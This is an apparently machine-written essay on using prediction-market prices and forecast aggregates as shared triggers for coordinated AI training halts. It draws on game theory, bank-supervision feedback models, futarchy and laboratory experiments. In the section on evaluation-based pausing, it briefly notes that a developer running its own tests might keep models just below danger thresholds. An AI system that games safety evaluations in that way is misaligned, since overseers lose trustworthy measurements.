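# Prediction markets and aggregated forecasts as shared triggers for action on AI

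## How a public forecast could set off a joint response

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A forecast aggregate combines many people's probability estimates into one number, usually a median or a weighted average, without any trading. Both produce public figures that people mostly use to learn about elections, interest rates or football, though some economists have argued that the figures could also guide decisions. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies said in public that the field should slow down, while many of their staff wrote that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. Companies in that position need a signal that all of them see at the same moment. A market price or a forecast aggregate on an AI milestone might serve if the companies had agreed beforehand on a trigger, a rule for what they would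 do when the figure crossed a certain value.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents per contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who puts the chance at 20% sells. The price settles where neither side wants to trade more, which is why people read 30 cents as roughly a 30% chance.

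In 2006, the economist Charles Manski calculated how far a market price can be from traders' average belief if each trader stakes the same fixed budget and cares only about expected profit. At a price of π, a dollar buys 1/π contracts on "yes" or 1/(1 − π) on "no". The number of contracts on each side must match, so a share π of the traders must hold beliefs above π. Those traders' beliefs could be anywhere from just above π to full certainty, and the others' could be anywhere from zero to just below π. The average belief can therefore lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π², which at a price of 50 cents is a range from 25% to 75%. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied in the same year that real traders grow more cautious as they stake more of their wealth. They found that, under common assumptions about this caution, the price equals or is close to the average belief weighted by wealth,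 a result that most people who quote market odds implicitly rely on.

The wait for a payout also distorts prices, mainly at the extremes. Suppose an event a year away has a 1% chance of happening, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 4 cents. To correct the price, a trader has to lock up 96 cents for an expected gain of 3 cents, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4%, she won't make the trade. Near 50 cents, the same effect can leave the price off by only about 2 cents in either direction.

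A forecast aggregate needs no traders, only a list of estimates and a rule for combining them. The choice of rule can determine whether a threshold for action is met. If five forecasters give 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the median is 30% and the average is 42%, so only the average would meet a 40% threshold. Sites that collect forecasts, such as Metaculus, may also give more weight to recent estimates or to people with good records.

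In a market, traders who stake more money have more influence on the forecast, and anyone who disagrees with the price can profit by trading against it. The organiser of an aggregate chooses the weights and often the forecasters. This keeps a rich trader from directly buying influence over the result, but it lets the organiser bias the result by choosing whom to ask. Aggregates can also cover questions on which no one could ever collect winnings from a bet.

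### Three developers and one number

Suppose three AI developers have each privately concluded that a slowdown is due. If all three halt their largest training runs, each values the result at +1, compared with 0 for carrying on. A developer that halts while a rival continues loses ground, which it values at −4. If a developer gives probability p to both rivals halting, its expected value from halting is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 80%. None of the three knows what the others think, so none puts p near 80%, and all carry on even though each would prefer a joint halt.

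Now suppose A learns from a leaked memo that B is worried too, but B does not know that A has read it. B still expects A to carry on. A can work this out, so A expects B to carry on as well. Exchanging messages may not solve this. Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that two parties who swap confirmations over an unreliable line may never act together, however many confirmations get through, because it is always uncertain whether the last one sent arrived. They lack common knowledge, which is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on.

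A public forecast can give developers common knowledge that a trigger for joint action has been reached. Suppose developers A, B and C have each declared that they will halt when the average price of a certain contract reaches 50 cents. On the day it does, A sees the price, knows that B and C see it, and knows that they know A sees it. Each developer then changes its estimate of what the other two will do that day, even if none of them learns anything new about AI from the price.

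This depends on the payoffs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer does best when its rivals halt and it carries on. If that outcome is worth +2 in the example, every developer carries on whatever it expects the others to do. A shared signal then achieves nothing, however accurate the forecast, and only inspection and penalties would help.

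Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described its own payoffs as the friendlier kind. In June 2026 it wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) quotes the statement at length. Such statements are easy to make, and the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this one as a pledge Anthropic will never have to keep, because one of its rivals will never stop. That seems too quick, since Anthropic would have to slow down or break its pledge if the condition were met. But the condition includes verification, which a market price can't provide even if it signals when to stop.

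### The parts of a trigger

A working trigger has at least six parts. The right-hand column gives an example to test against the evidence, in which three developers would halt for 90 days if the price of a contract on an AI milestone being reached by the end of 2027 averages 50 cents over 14 days.

| Part | What the parties must settle | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The event, the deadline, and who rules on whether it happened | A stated AI milestone occurs by 31 December 2027 |
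| Source | The exchange or aggregate that supplies the number | One named contract on one named exchange |
| Threshold | The value at which the response is due | 50 cents |
| Averaging period | How long the number must hold up | 14 days |
| Response | The action and its length | A 90-day halt to the largest training runs |
| Parties | The organisations that have committed themselves | Three developers |

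Averaging the price over 14 days keeps a brief spike from setting off the trigger, but it also delays the response to real news. If the price has stood at 40 cents and someone pushes it to 95 for a single day, the average reaches only about 44, which is below the 50-cent threshold. If real news lifts the price from 40 to 70 and it stays there, the average crosses 50 on the fifth day, even if the market reacted within minutes.

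A fixed threshold also changes meaning as the deadline approaches. A price of 50 cents with twelve months left implies about a 6% chance of reaching the milestone in each month. With two months left, the same price implies about 29% a month, which is far more urgent. Even if the price is well calibrated, the milestone will miss the deadline in about half the cases where the price crosses 50 cents, and the parties have to want a halt on those terms. They also face the feedback problem, since a halt would itself delay the milestone and traders have to factor that into the price.

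Some questions will not work at all, such as a contract on human extinction, which nobody would be left to collect on. A milestone contract has to name a warning sign that appears while there are still people and exchanges to settle the bet.

### The case for using a forecast

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed the boldest version of this idea in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on its value if a policy passes and its value if the policy fails. The exchange would cancel these conditional contracts and return the money if their condition was not met. The policy would become law if the prices clearly implied higher welfare with it than without it. Hanson's prices compare two courses of action, whereas the trigger in the running example uses a single price on a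 single event. That price doesn't show whether a halt would help, so the developers must have settled that among themselves beforehand.

In *The Promise of Prediction Markets* (2008), 22 scholars, including the economists Kenneth Arrow, Thomas Schelling and Vernon Smith, made a more modest case. They argued that market forecasts could substantially improve decisions in business and government, and asked US regulators for a safe harbour for small-stakes markets. They did not propose that anyone commit to acting on the prices.

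The closest published proposal for AI is a 2026 essay, *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, whose author works at Sentinel, an organisation that watches for signs of large catastrophes. It proposes putting 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, an exchange that runs on cryptocurrency, with $1 million of liquidity each. (Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves noticeably.) It argues that probabilities from these markets would create common knowledge about possible futures, and that funders could then tie money to them. A funder might promise $100 million if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage, and release the money when a trusted forecast of such an attack reaches 5%, 50% or 75%, perhaps long before any attack. A funder who doubts the threat could still make this promise as a hedge against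 being wrong.

That is an easier trigger than one for a joint halt, because a funder who pays out at a forecast of 5% doesn't need anyone else to pay out at the same time. If the forecast was wrong, the funder has spent money on preparation, but a developer that halts by mistake, or halts alone, may lose its position.

Advocates of market prices make three claims that also apply to the harder case. First, prices move within minutes of news, while legislatures take months or years to act. Second, no company or state issues the number, so a developer need not trust a rival's safety team or a foreign ministry, though someone may still have to sponsor the market to make it deep enough. This second claim holds only while nobody with a stake in the halt can move the price cheaply. Third, traders lose money when they are wrong, whereas a commentator can wrongly insist for years that the milestone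 is near, or that it will never come, without losing any. The third claim is the most distinctive.

A price also has to reach people to become common knowledge, and prediction market odds are becoming easier to see. Google announced in November 2025 that Google Finance would show odds from Polymarket and from Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. In July 2026, OpenAI began to display live Kalshi odds on World Cup matches in ChatGPT's search results, as Dina reported in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (2026). The display names Kalshi but does not link to it, and users cannot bet in ChatGPT. These odds cover only football, but if similar displays came to cover contracts on AI milestones, an AI developer would control one of the places where the public sees a price meant to restrain that developer.

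The Sentinel essay acknowledges several limits. Good forecasts may reach a few years ahead in geopolitics, but the horizon might be much shorter in AI. The real threat may be one that nobody thought to write a question about. Organisers can turn forecasts into propaganda by asking leading questions or picking sympathetic forecasters. The essay also expresses doubt that $100 million of Polymarket liquidity would be the most efficient use of the money.

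### The demand for a shared signal in 2026

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace frontier AI development, but did not ask for a pause. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*). Another, John Schulman, saw the statement's main value as building shared awareness of the need for coordination (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). His comment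 is close to the argument from common knowledge, applied to a letter instead of a forecast.

The heads of the companies followed. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which calls for outside evaluators inside each company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democracies, then global coordination. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Eleven weeks later *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement. This suggests that common knowledge of a shared wish is not enough to produce a joint slowdown, since the companies had made their wish public without setting a date, a measure or an action to take.

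Some developers did slow down alone for limited periods. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify that delay, because only the company saw the original date. These episodes are evidence against the strict claim that no developer will slow down unless the others do, but they do not show that any developer would accept a 90-day halt alone.

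By the end of November, both companies were describing what a common measure might look like. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company complains that it makes grave safety decisions without knowing whether other labs work to comparable standards. It proposes capability thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better), alongside other evaluations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable and asks for a slowdown required by law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his plan would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds, but he gives no values for them. The waiting period is narrower than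 the halt in the running example because training on other models could continue.

### The main rival: a failed safety evaluation

In the best-developed alternative, a test of an actual model triggers the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a five-step scheme. Developers first test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers are notified and stop work on similar models. The first developer then investigates and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model passes a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the danger threshold that triggered the pause. During the pause, developers also restrict access to similar models already on the market and hold back related research.

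The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mostly in who enforces it:

- In a voluntary pause, public pressure is the only sanction.
- Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with penalties.
- With a mutual auditor, one outside organisation tests everyone's models, tells the others about a failure and decides when work may resume.
- Under a legal requirement, a regulator does the enforcing.

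Alaga and Schuett regard the mutual auditor as close to the best balance of what is desirable and what is feasible.

An evaluation has advantages over a price. It tests a particular model, so everyone knows what to stop and what to fix, and a later test can end the pause. A price of 50 cents on a milestone does not identify a model, and the 90-day halt ends on schedule whether or not anything has become safer. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and a market price provides only the first.

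An evaluation can only catch a dangerous model after someone has built it, while a forecast can move earlier. Evaluations also depend on access that developers control, and Alaga and Schuett concede that a developer who runs its own tests may, knowingly or not, keep its models just below the danger thresholds. They leave those thresholds undefined. They also note that a developer who has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause in order to catch up. A trader working for that developer would have the same incentive. The two kinds of trigger could be combined, with a change in the market price triggering extra tests and the test results determining whether to pause, so that the price would not have to be reliable enough to justify a pause by itself.

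No developer or government had announced a market trigger by early December 2026. The proposals above rely on evaluations, perplexity or an agency's judgement. Markets have so far forecast pauses but have not caused any. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

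### Competitors who stop together

Any joint halt raises antitrust concerns, whatever triggers it. US courts usually condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without considering a justification, and Felstead warns that a formal pausing agreement could fall under that rule. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor would be easier to defend, though one firm's failure would still limit another's output. The features that make a pause credible, such as commitment and penalties for defection, are also evidence that an agreement exists. Three separate pledges that name the same contract and the same 50-cent threshold would probably face similar legal uncertainty. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that a class action filed on 18 September already accuses the four companies of an illegal deal, based largely on their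 public statements six days earlier. The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually. Federal antitrust officials doubt that AI companies need an exemption and have offered to meet labs that have concrete concerns, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the existing guidance, written for sharing information on cyber threats, does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development. Felstead considers a law that orders developers to stop at set thresholds the cleanest solution, since obeying it would not be a conspiracy, but also the least likely in the near term.

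## When the price itself decides the response

Even if the three developers find a lawful way to make their pledge, they still face the feedback problem, because traders must account for a halt that the price itself would trigger. Economists encountered this problem in central banking and bank supervision long before anyone proposed a trigger for AI. They found that sometimes no price, or more than one price, is consistent with the rule.

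### When no price fits the rule

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system causes a certain kind of harm within a year. The chance of harm is 60% without a response and 10% with one. Everyone knows these figures, and the authorities have promised to respond whenever the price is 40 cents or more. At 60 cents they would respond, so the contract would be worth 10 cents and traders would sell. At 10 cents they would not respond, so it would be worth 60 cents and traders would buy. No price can match the contract's value, because any price of 40 cents or more makes it worth 10 cents and any lower price makes it worth 60.

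One fix is to randomize the response at the threshold. If the authorities respond with probability q when the price is exactly 40 cents, the chance of harm is 60 − 50q percent, which equals 40% when q is 0.4. But the right q depends on how likely harm is without a response. If that likelihood were 90%, q would have to be 0.625, and the price would still be 40 cents, so the authorities could not tell from the price which q to use. They would already need to know how great the danger was, which is what they hoped to learn from the market.

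A response that grows more likely as the price rises gets around this. Suppose the probability of a response rises linearly from zero at 30 cents to certainty at 50 cents. The price then settles at about 38.6 cents if the danger without a response is 60%, and at 42 cents if it is 90%. Each level of danger has its own price, so the authorities can infer the danger from the price. But they respond only 43% of the time when the danger is 60%, and 60% of the time when it is 90%, although they would have liked to respond every time. The 30-point difference in danger also changes the price by less than 4 cents, so a one-cent error in the price misstates the danger by roughly nine points.

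Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found the same problem in proposals for central banks to base policy on private inflation forecasts. Suppose a bank adjusts interest rates until the average private forecast equals its 2% target. If the policy works, the forecast is 2% whatever shocks have hit the economy, so the bank can't use it to work out where to set rates. In their model, where prices adjust slowly and shocks hit both supply and demand, strict targeting of the forecast was typically inconsistent with any equilibrium in which people forecast rationally, and looser forecast-based rules were prone to multiple equilibria. They concluded that a central bank may find useful information in private forecasts but must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

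Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, objects that Bernanke and Woodford assume all forecasters share one true model and true information. If that were so, he writes, the bank could hire one of them. Nobody has the true model, and he wants the bank to combine its own forecast with private ones. His objection weakens Bernanke and Woodford's advice to rely on one's own model more than it weakens their result. The bank still learns nothing from forecasters who disagree if its policy always brings their average forecast back to 2%. The advice is not much help to AI developers, who have no model of AI progress as well tested as a central bank's model of inflation.

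### When two prices fit the rule

A response can also make the event more likely. Suppose a contract pays $1 if two states clash over AI within a year, and one of them has announced that it will put its forces on alert if the price reaches 40 cents. The chance of a clash is 30% without the alert and 60% with it. Prices of 30 cents and 60 cents would then both be accurate, because only the higher one triggers the alert. Which price the market settles on depends only on what traders expect.

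This also changes the cost of manipulation. A trader who buys at 30 cents and pushes the price past 40 triggers the alert, and her contracts are then worth 60 cents each. In the earlier case, where the response cuts the chance of harm to 10%, the same trade would leave her with contracts worth 10 cents each.

The most detailed work on such triggers is about bank bonds that convert into shares when the bank's share price falls to a set level. Conversion is meant to reduce a weak bank's debt without a rescue. The share price determines whether the bonds convert, but it also depends on whether they convert. For a bank with 100 shares, $200 of these bonds and a trigger at $5 a share, the table shows how the outcome depends on the number of new shares the bondholders receive.

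| New shares issued | Bank's value after other debts | Share price if bonds stay | Share price if bonds convert | Consistent price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $800 | $6.00 | $4.00 | Both |
| 20 | $680 | $4.80 | $5.67 | Neither |
| 40 | $680 | $4.80 | $4.86 | $4.86 only |

Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang argued in 2015 that a design has exactly one consistent price only if conversion moves no value between shareholders and bondholders at the trigger. In the last row, 40 shares at $5 are worth exactly the $200 of debt they replace. This condition would be hard to meet, because a real bond's terms would have to stay exactly balanced. But Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, found an error that invalidates Sundaresan and Wang's first theorem. They showed that a single equilibrium can exist even when conversion penalises shareholders,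 a case in which Sundaresan and Wang had found several.

Timing accounts for much of the difference. Glasserman and Nouri (2016), in *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure*, found that several equilibria are possible when trading happens at separate moments, but that continuous trading largely prevents this because the price adjusts as it nears the trigger. Their main condition for an equilibrium to exist is that the effect of conversion matches the direction in which the price crosses the trigger. A share price falls to its trigger, so conversion should hurt shareholders.

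A pledge to halt AI training has the opposite effect. The price of the milestone contract rises past its threshold, and the halt pushes it back down. The bond results do not strictly cover an AI contract, but they suggest that a corrective response, which is the kind the developers want, is the hardest to tie to a price.

### Reading a price that already includes the response

Authorities could look at the price, work out what it implies and then decide, rather than bind themselves to a threshold. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, studied how well this works for a bank supervisor or similar authority. In their model, traders collectively know the bank's condition exactly, while the supervisor has only a rough estimate. Intervening raises the bank's value but costs the supervisor something, so the supervisor wants to intervene only when the bank is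 weak enough.

Suppose he wants to intervene if the bank would otherwise be worth less than 50, and intervention adds 20. If traders know the bank is worth 45 without intervention, they expect him to step in, so they price it at 65. If they know it is worth 65 without intervention, they expect him to stay out and they also price it at 65, so he can't tell from the price alone whether to act.

He can tell the two banks apart if his own information is accurate enough. If his estimate is never off by more than 8, it lies between 37 and 53 for the weak bank and between 57 and 73 for the sound one, so the ranges don't overlap. If it can be off by 15, an estimate of 55 fits both. The threshold is a maximum error of 10, which is half the effect of intervention. Below it, there is an equilibrium in which he always acts as he would with full knowledge, though close to the threshold there are also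 equilibria in which he intervenes too often if he watches share prices, or too rarely if he watches debt prices. Above it, he can no longer always act as he would like, and if the error is large enough there is no equilibrium at all. Bond and colleagues interpret the lack of an equilibrium as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices because they would lose money.

So the price is most useful to someone who already knows a good deal. AI developers have their own evaluations, which is a reason to use them alongside a market rather than follow the price mechanically. A supervisor who commits in advance to act on the price alone avoids a breakdown, but Bond and colleagues proved that, over a range at least as wide as the effect of intervention, he must then depart from the actions he prefers. The departure can be large, as with the sloped rule above, which responds to a 90%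 danger only 60% of the time.

Acting on prices can also discourage the trading that makes them informative. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know when the government will use the price to correct the problem. In the example of AI harm, suppose the price is 30 cents and a trader learns that the probability of harm without a response is 60%. If she could buy without affecting the response, she would expect to gain 30 cents a contract. If her buying helps trigger the response, each contract is worth 10 cents and she loses 20, so she may choose not to trade.

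### A halt priced into the milestone contract

In the running example, with its 50-cent threshold, the feedback problem gets worse the more a halt would lower the chance of the milestone, so a more effective halt is harder to trigger with this contract. If a halt would lower the chance from 60% to 55%, a price of 55 cents triggers the halt and remains correct during it. If a halt would lower the chance from 60% to 45%, no price is correct, because 60 cents would trigger the halt and 45 cents would not.

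We can roughly estimate the gap by assuming that the milestone has a steady chance of arriving each month and that the halt stops all progress toward it for three months.

| Time left when the halt starts | Chances without a halt for which no price fits |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 50% to 60% |
| 6 months | 50% to 75% |
| 3 months | 50% or more |

The trigger could therefore never work as written in the last three months. These figures are upper bounds, because other developers would continue, and the three companies would continue any work that doesn't need a large training run. Averaging the price over 14 days would not solve this problem either, because traders can see the average approaching 50 cents and price in the halt before it begins.

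Doubts about the pledge also affect the price. Suppose a halt would cut the chance from 60% to 45%, and traders see an even chance that the developers will keep their word. Once the threshold is crossed, the contract is worth 52.5 cents, which is above 50 and therefore consistent with the rule. A consistent price exists as long as traders put the chance of a halt at two-thirds or less. So the trigger works in theory if traders seriously doubt the pledge, and stops working if the developers convince everyone they will keep it. Someone who sees a price of 52 cents can't tell whether traders are relaxed about AI or sceptical about the pledge.

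### Changing the question

The simplest remedy is to ask about something the response can't affect. A contract might pay $1 if a model that has already finished training scores above a certain level on a test next month. A halt to future training runs can't change that model, so traders don't have to allow for one when they price the contract. But a halt can do more to change outcomes that are further away, so this remedy gives up much of the early warning that is a forecast's main advantage over an evaluation.

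The market could also include a contract on the response itself, which pays if the supervisor intervenes. Bond and colleagues prove that if traders can buy this contract too, the only equilibrium is the one in which the supervisor acts as he would with full knowledge, however poor his own information. In the bank example, a price of 65 means the bank is sound if the second contract trades at zero, but weak and expected to be rescued if it trades at $1.

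Suppose everyone knows that a halt would lower the chance of the AI milestone by 15 points. The developers could multiply the market's probability of a halt by 15 cents, add the result to the price of the milestone contract, and halt if the total is at least 50 cents. If the chance without a halt is 60%, the milestone contract trades at 45 cents and the halt contract at $1, so the total is 60 cents and the developers halt. If the chance without a halt is 45%, the milestone contract also trades at 45 cents, but the halt contract trades at zero, so the total is 45 cents and the developers continue.

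This solution requires the developers to know how much a halt would achieve. If they estimate the effect at 15 percentage points when it is really 5, and the chance without a halt is 48%, then halting and carrying on are both consistent with the rule. If they underestimate the effect, there may be no consistent outcome. Outsiders must also be able to verify the halt, since someone has to settle the second contract. A contract on Anthropic's delay to its next training run, for instance, would have been hard to settle.

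### Conditional contracts and the effect of a halt

The developers could also use a conditional contract on the milestone, with refunds for everyone if there is a halt. Traders would then not have to price in the delay a halt would cause.

However, this contract has a serious flaw when it is used as a trigger. If the developers always halt at 50 cents, any price of 50 or more leads to a refund. Someone who wants a halt can push the price to 51 cents, or to 99, and get their money back. Faking a high price is no longer costly, because the price is tested against events only when it is below the threshold.

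More ambitiously, a pair of conditional contracts could be used to compare the outcomes expected with and without an action. Hanson's *Conditional Markets* uses the example of a government deciding whether to move troops. One price gives the chance of war if the troops move, and another gives the chance if they stay. Futarchy, Hanson's proposal to vote on values and bet on beliefs, rests on such comparisons. In principle, the developers could use one to judge whether a halt would help.

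The chance of harm when developers halt can differ from the effect of halting on that chance. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the dangerous world, serious harm has an 80% chance without a halt and a 50% chance with one. In the calm world, the figures are 10% and 5%. The developers can tell from private tests which world they are in, and they halt only in the dangerous one. Traders know all of this except which world they are in, so they price harm at 50 cents if there is a halt and 10 cents if there isn't. These prices make a halt seem to raise the chance of harm fivefold, although it lowers the chance in both worlds.

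In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight compares this to a problem with observational studies, where people who take a medicine may be sicker to begin with. The earlier *Prediction Markets are Confounded* used a US presidential election to argue that the same error could lead a society under futarchy to choose the wrong policy.

Hanson accepts that the problem exists. In *Decision Selection Bias* he explains it with the case of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive, and in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he notes that he was discussing it in a talk in 1999. The dispute is over how much damage it does. He proposes three remedies:

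- Let people with access to the decision-maker's information trade. In the example, the developers' staff would move the prices to 50 and 80 cents in the dangerous world, and the comparison would correctly favour a halt.
- Announce the timing of the decision just before it is made, so that traders need not worry that it will depend on information they haven't seen.
- Make some decisions at random.

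In full futarchy the prices make the decision, so no official with secret evidence is left to bias them. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that prices can still be biased, because new information can arrive between a trade and the decision. Suppose that policy A is known to have a 60% chance of success, while policy B is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance, and a study will soon show which. A contract on B is worth close to 90 cents today, because traders get their money back if the study is bad and the market rejects B. If the decision unexpectedly comes before the study, the market picks B, even though its average chance of success is only 50%.

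Announcing when the decision will be made deals with this case, and a decision needs only the right ranking of the options, not exact probabilities. Hanson's replies therefore seem adequate for choices that can wait for a fixed date and whose relevant evidence can reach traders. A halt to AI training may meet neither condition, since companies keep much of the evidence secret and the danger could arise at any time. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* adds that the good record of ordinary prediction markets doesn't carry over to markets that make decisions, because ordinary prices have no effect on what they predict. An AI contract that has forecast well while nobody acted on it may therefore forecast less well once a halt depends on it.

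### Acting at random and keeping traders honest

Randomizing the decision solves the problem of causation only if the contracts are limited to the cases decided at random. In the example with two worlds, if a coin decides one time in ten and the developers decide as before the rest of the time, a contract on harm trades at about 48 cents with a halt and 13.5 cents without one. That comparison is almost as misleading as before. If the contracts count only when the coin decides, the prices are 27.5 and 45 cents, which correctly shows that a halt helps on average.

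This accuracy requires the exchange to cancel nine contracts in ten. A trader who corrects a 20-cent error can therefore expect to earn only 2 cents per contract, and her money is tied up in the meantime. Someone who ran a thousand such markets could announce that all but one, chosen at random, would be cancelled, and let traders use the same money in all of them. That might suit a firm with many small decisions, but three AI developers won't have a thousand decisions to make about halting.

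Traders may also try to steer the decision. *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, studies markets used to pick whichever option has the best predicted outcome. Suppose the market gives a 70% chance of a year without a serious AI accident if the developers carry on, and 40% if they halt. One trader knows that the true figures are 75% and 72%. If she corrects both prices, the developers carry on, her contracts on a halt are cancelled, and she earns only a small profit for moving the carry-on price from 70 to 75 cents. If she leaves the carry-on price at 70 and buys contracts on a halt until they reach 71 cents, the developers halt. She has bought contracts worth 72 cents at prices from 40 to 71, and the developers have taken the slightly worse option.

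Othman and Sandholm showed that a single expert can be paid so that she gains by recommending the best option, but that in a market with several traders, someone can always have an incentive to misreport. Yiling Chen and co-authors offered a solution in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). Traders who consider only their next trade have a reason to be honest if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices, and if payouts grow as that chance shrinks. An option chosen one time in a hundred has to pay a hundred times as much when it is chosen, to make up for the times it pays nothing.

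The chance of a random choice can be very small, so the decision-maker can nearly always follow the market. But whoever runs the market then needs enough money for very large payouts, and the decision-maker has to go through with the rare bad choice. For the three developers, that might mean carrying on because of a lottery result when the market's estimate of the danger was at its highest. The draw would have to be public and bind all three, or one could carry on alone and blame the lottery. A board of directors seems unlikely to agree to this, and a government even less likely to defend it after an accident. Randomness looks more practical for smaller responses, such as extra safety tests, where the wrong choice does little harm.

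### How large the effects might be

These models prove that feedback can break a trigger, but they don't measure how often it would. They also depend on assumptions that real markets don't meet. Bond and colleagues assume that traders collectively know the truth exactly. When they tried giving both traders and the supervisor imperfect information, the mathematics became so difficult that they could confirm only two basic results. A real market also always has a last traded price, even where no price is consistent in theory. That price might hover below the threshold or swing back and forth across it, and the theory doesn't predict which.

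Banking offers some evidence that this feedback occurs. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Robert DeYoung and co-authors, which found that the price of weaker banks' debt rose after unexpectedly poor examination ratings, as one would expect if investors thought supervisors would step in. Other studies they cite found only a weak link between the price of bank debt and risk when government support was more likely. None of these studies measures the effect for an AI contract. Laboratory experiments have tested price triggers directly, and banks have issued large amounts of convertible bonds, though most have triggers based on accounting ratios instead of share prices.

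In the running example, the most important unknown is how much a 90-day halt would change the chance of the milestone. If the halt lowered that chance by 2 points, the trigger would fail only when the chance without a halt was between 50% and 52%. If the halt lowered it by 30 points, the trigger would fail anywhere between 50% and 80%.

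## What controlled experiments show

In a laboratory market, the experimenter sets the asset's value, and so can see when the price is wrong and when acting on it is a mistake. On a real exchange nobody can check this for a single contract, because a 30% forecast is consistent with either outcome. Economists have used laboratory markets to test two worries about a trigger: that traders will price in the response, and that someone will push the price to get the response they want. They have also placed random bets on real exchanges to see how long the effect on the price lasts.

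### Triggers in a market of students

Davis, Korenok and Prescott (2013), in *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers*, built a small version of the convertible bank bonds. Ten traders exchanged an asset worth between $2 and $8, with a new value in each trading period. If the median price over 110 seconds of trading fell below $5, a "conversion" raised the asset's value by $2 in some sessions and lowered it by $2 in others. In other sessions, three participants playing regulators saw the median price and each decided whether to convert, and the experimenters picked one of their decisions at random to take effect. Regulators earned money by converting when the original value was below $5 and not converting when it was above. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018),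 424 students took part in 34 sessions.

A conversion that adds $2 works like a corrective halt. Under the fixed rule, no price is then consistent with an asset worth between $3 and $5, which is a third of the possible range. If conversion subtracts $2, two prices are consistent with an asset worth between $5 and $7.

Under both the fixed rule and the regulators, conversion often went wrong when the asset's value was close to $5 but worked quite well when the value was further away. Regulators also made mistakes when conversion lowered the value, even though in theory each value then has its own price, so a regulator should be able to infer the value from the price.

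AI developers would therefore find it fairly easy to act on a price of 10 or 90 cents. But the laboratory asset jumped to a new value every period, whereas the chance of an AI milestone may rise slowly over months. The price would then have to pass through the range around the threshold, where it is harder to act on, and might stay there for weeks.

Davis and colleagues also tested the remedy that Bond and colleagues had proved would work, a second market on whether the regulator will intervene. With this extra forecast available, prices followed the asset's value more closely and regulators erred over a much narrower range of values, but the total number of errors hardly fell. The proof assumes that everyone can work out what everyone else will infer from two prices at once, which may be too hard for students with under two minutes to trade. Professional traders would have longer, but the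 result still gives reason to doubt that a contract on the halt would by itself fix the developers' trigger.

Davis and Prescott (2017) ran a second experiment with 234 students in which they changed the regulators' situation. Some regulators faced a penalty for converting wrongly, others had a 50% chance of learning the asset's true value before deciding, and a third group could pay to wait for better information.

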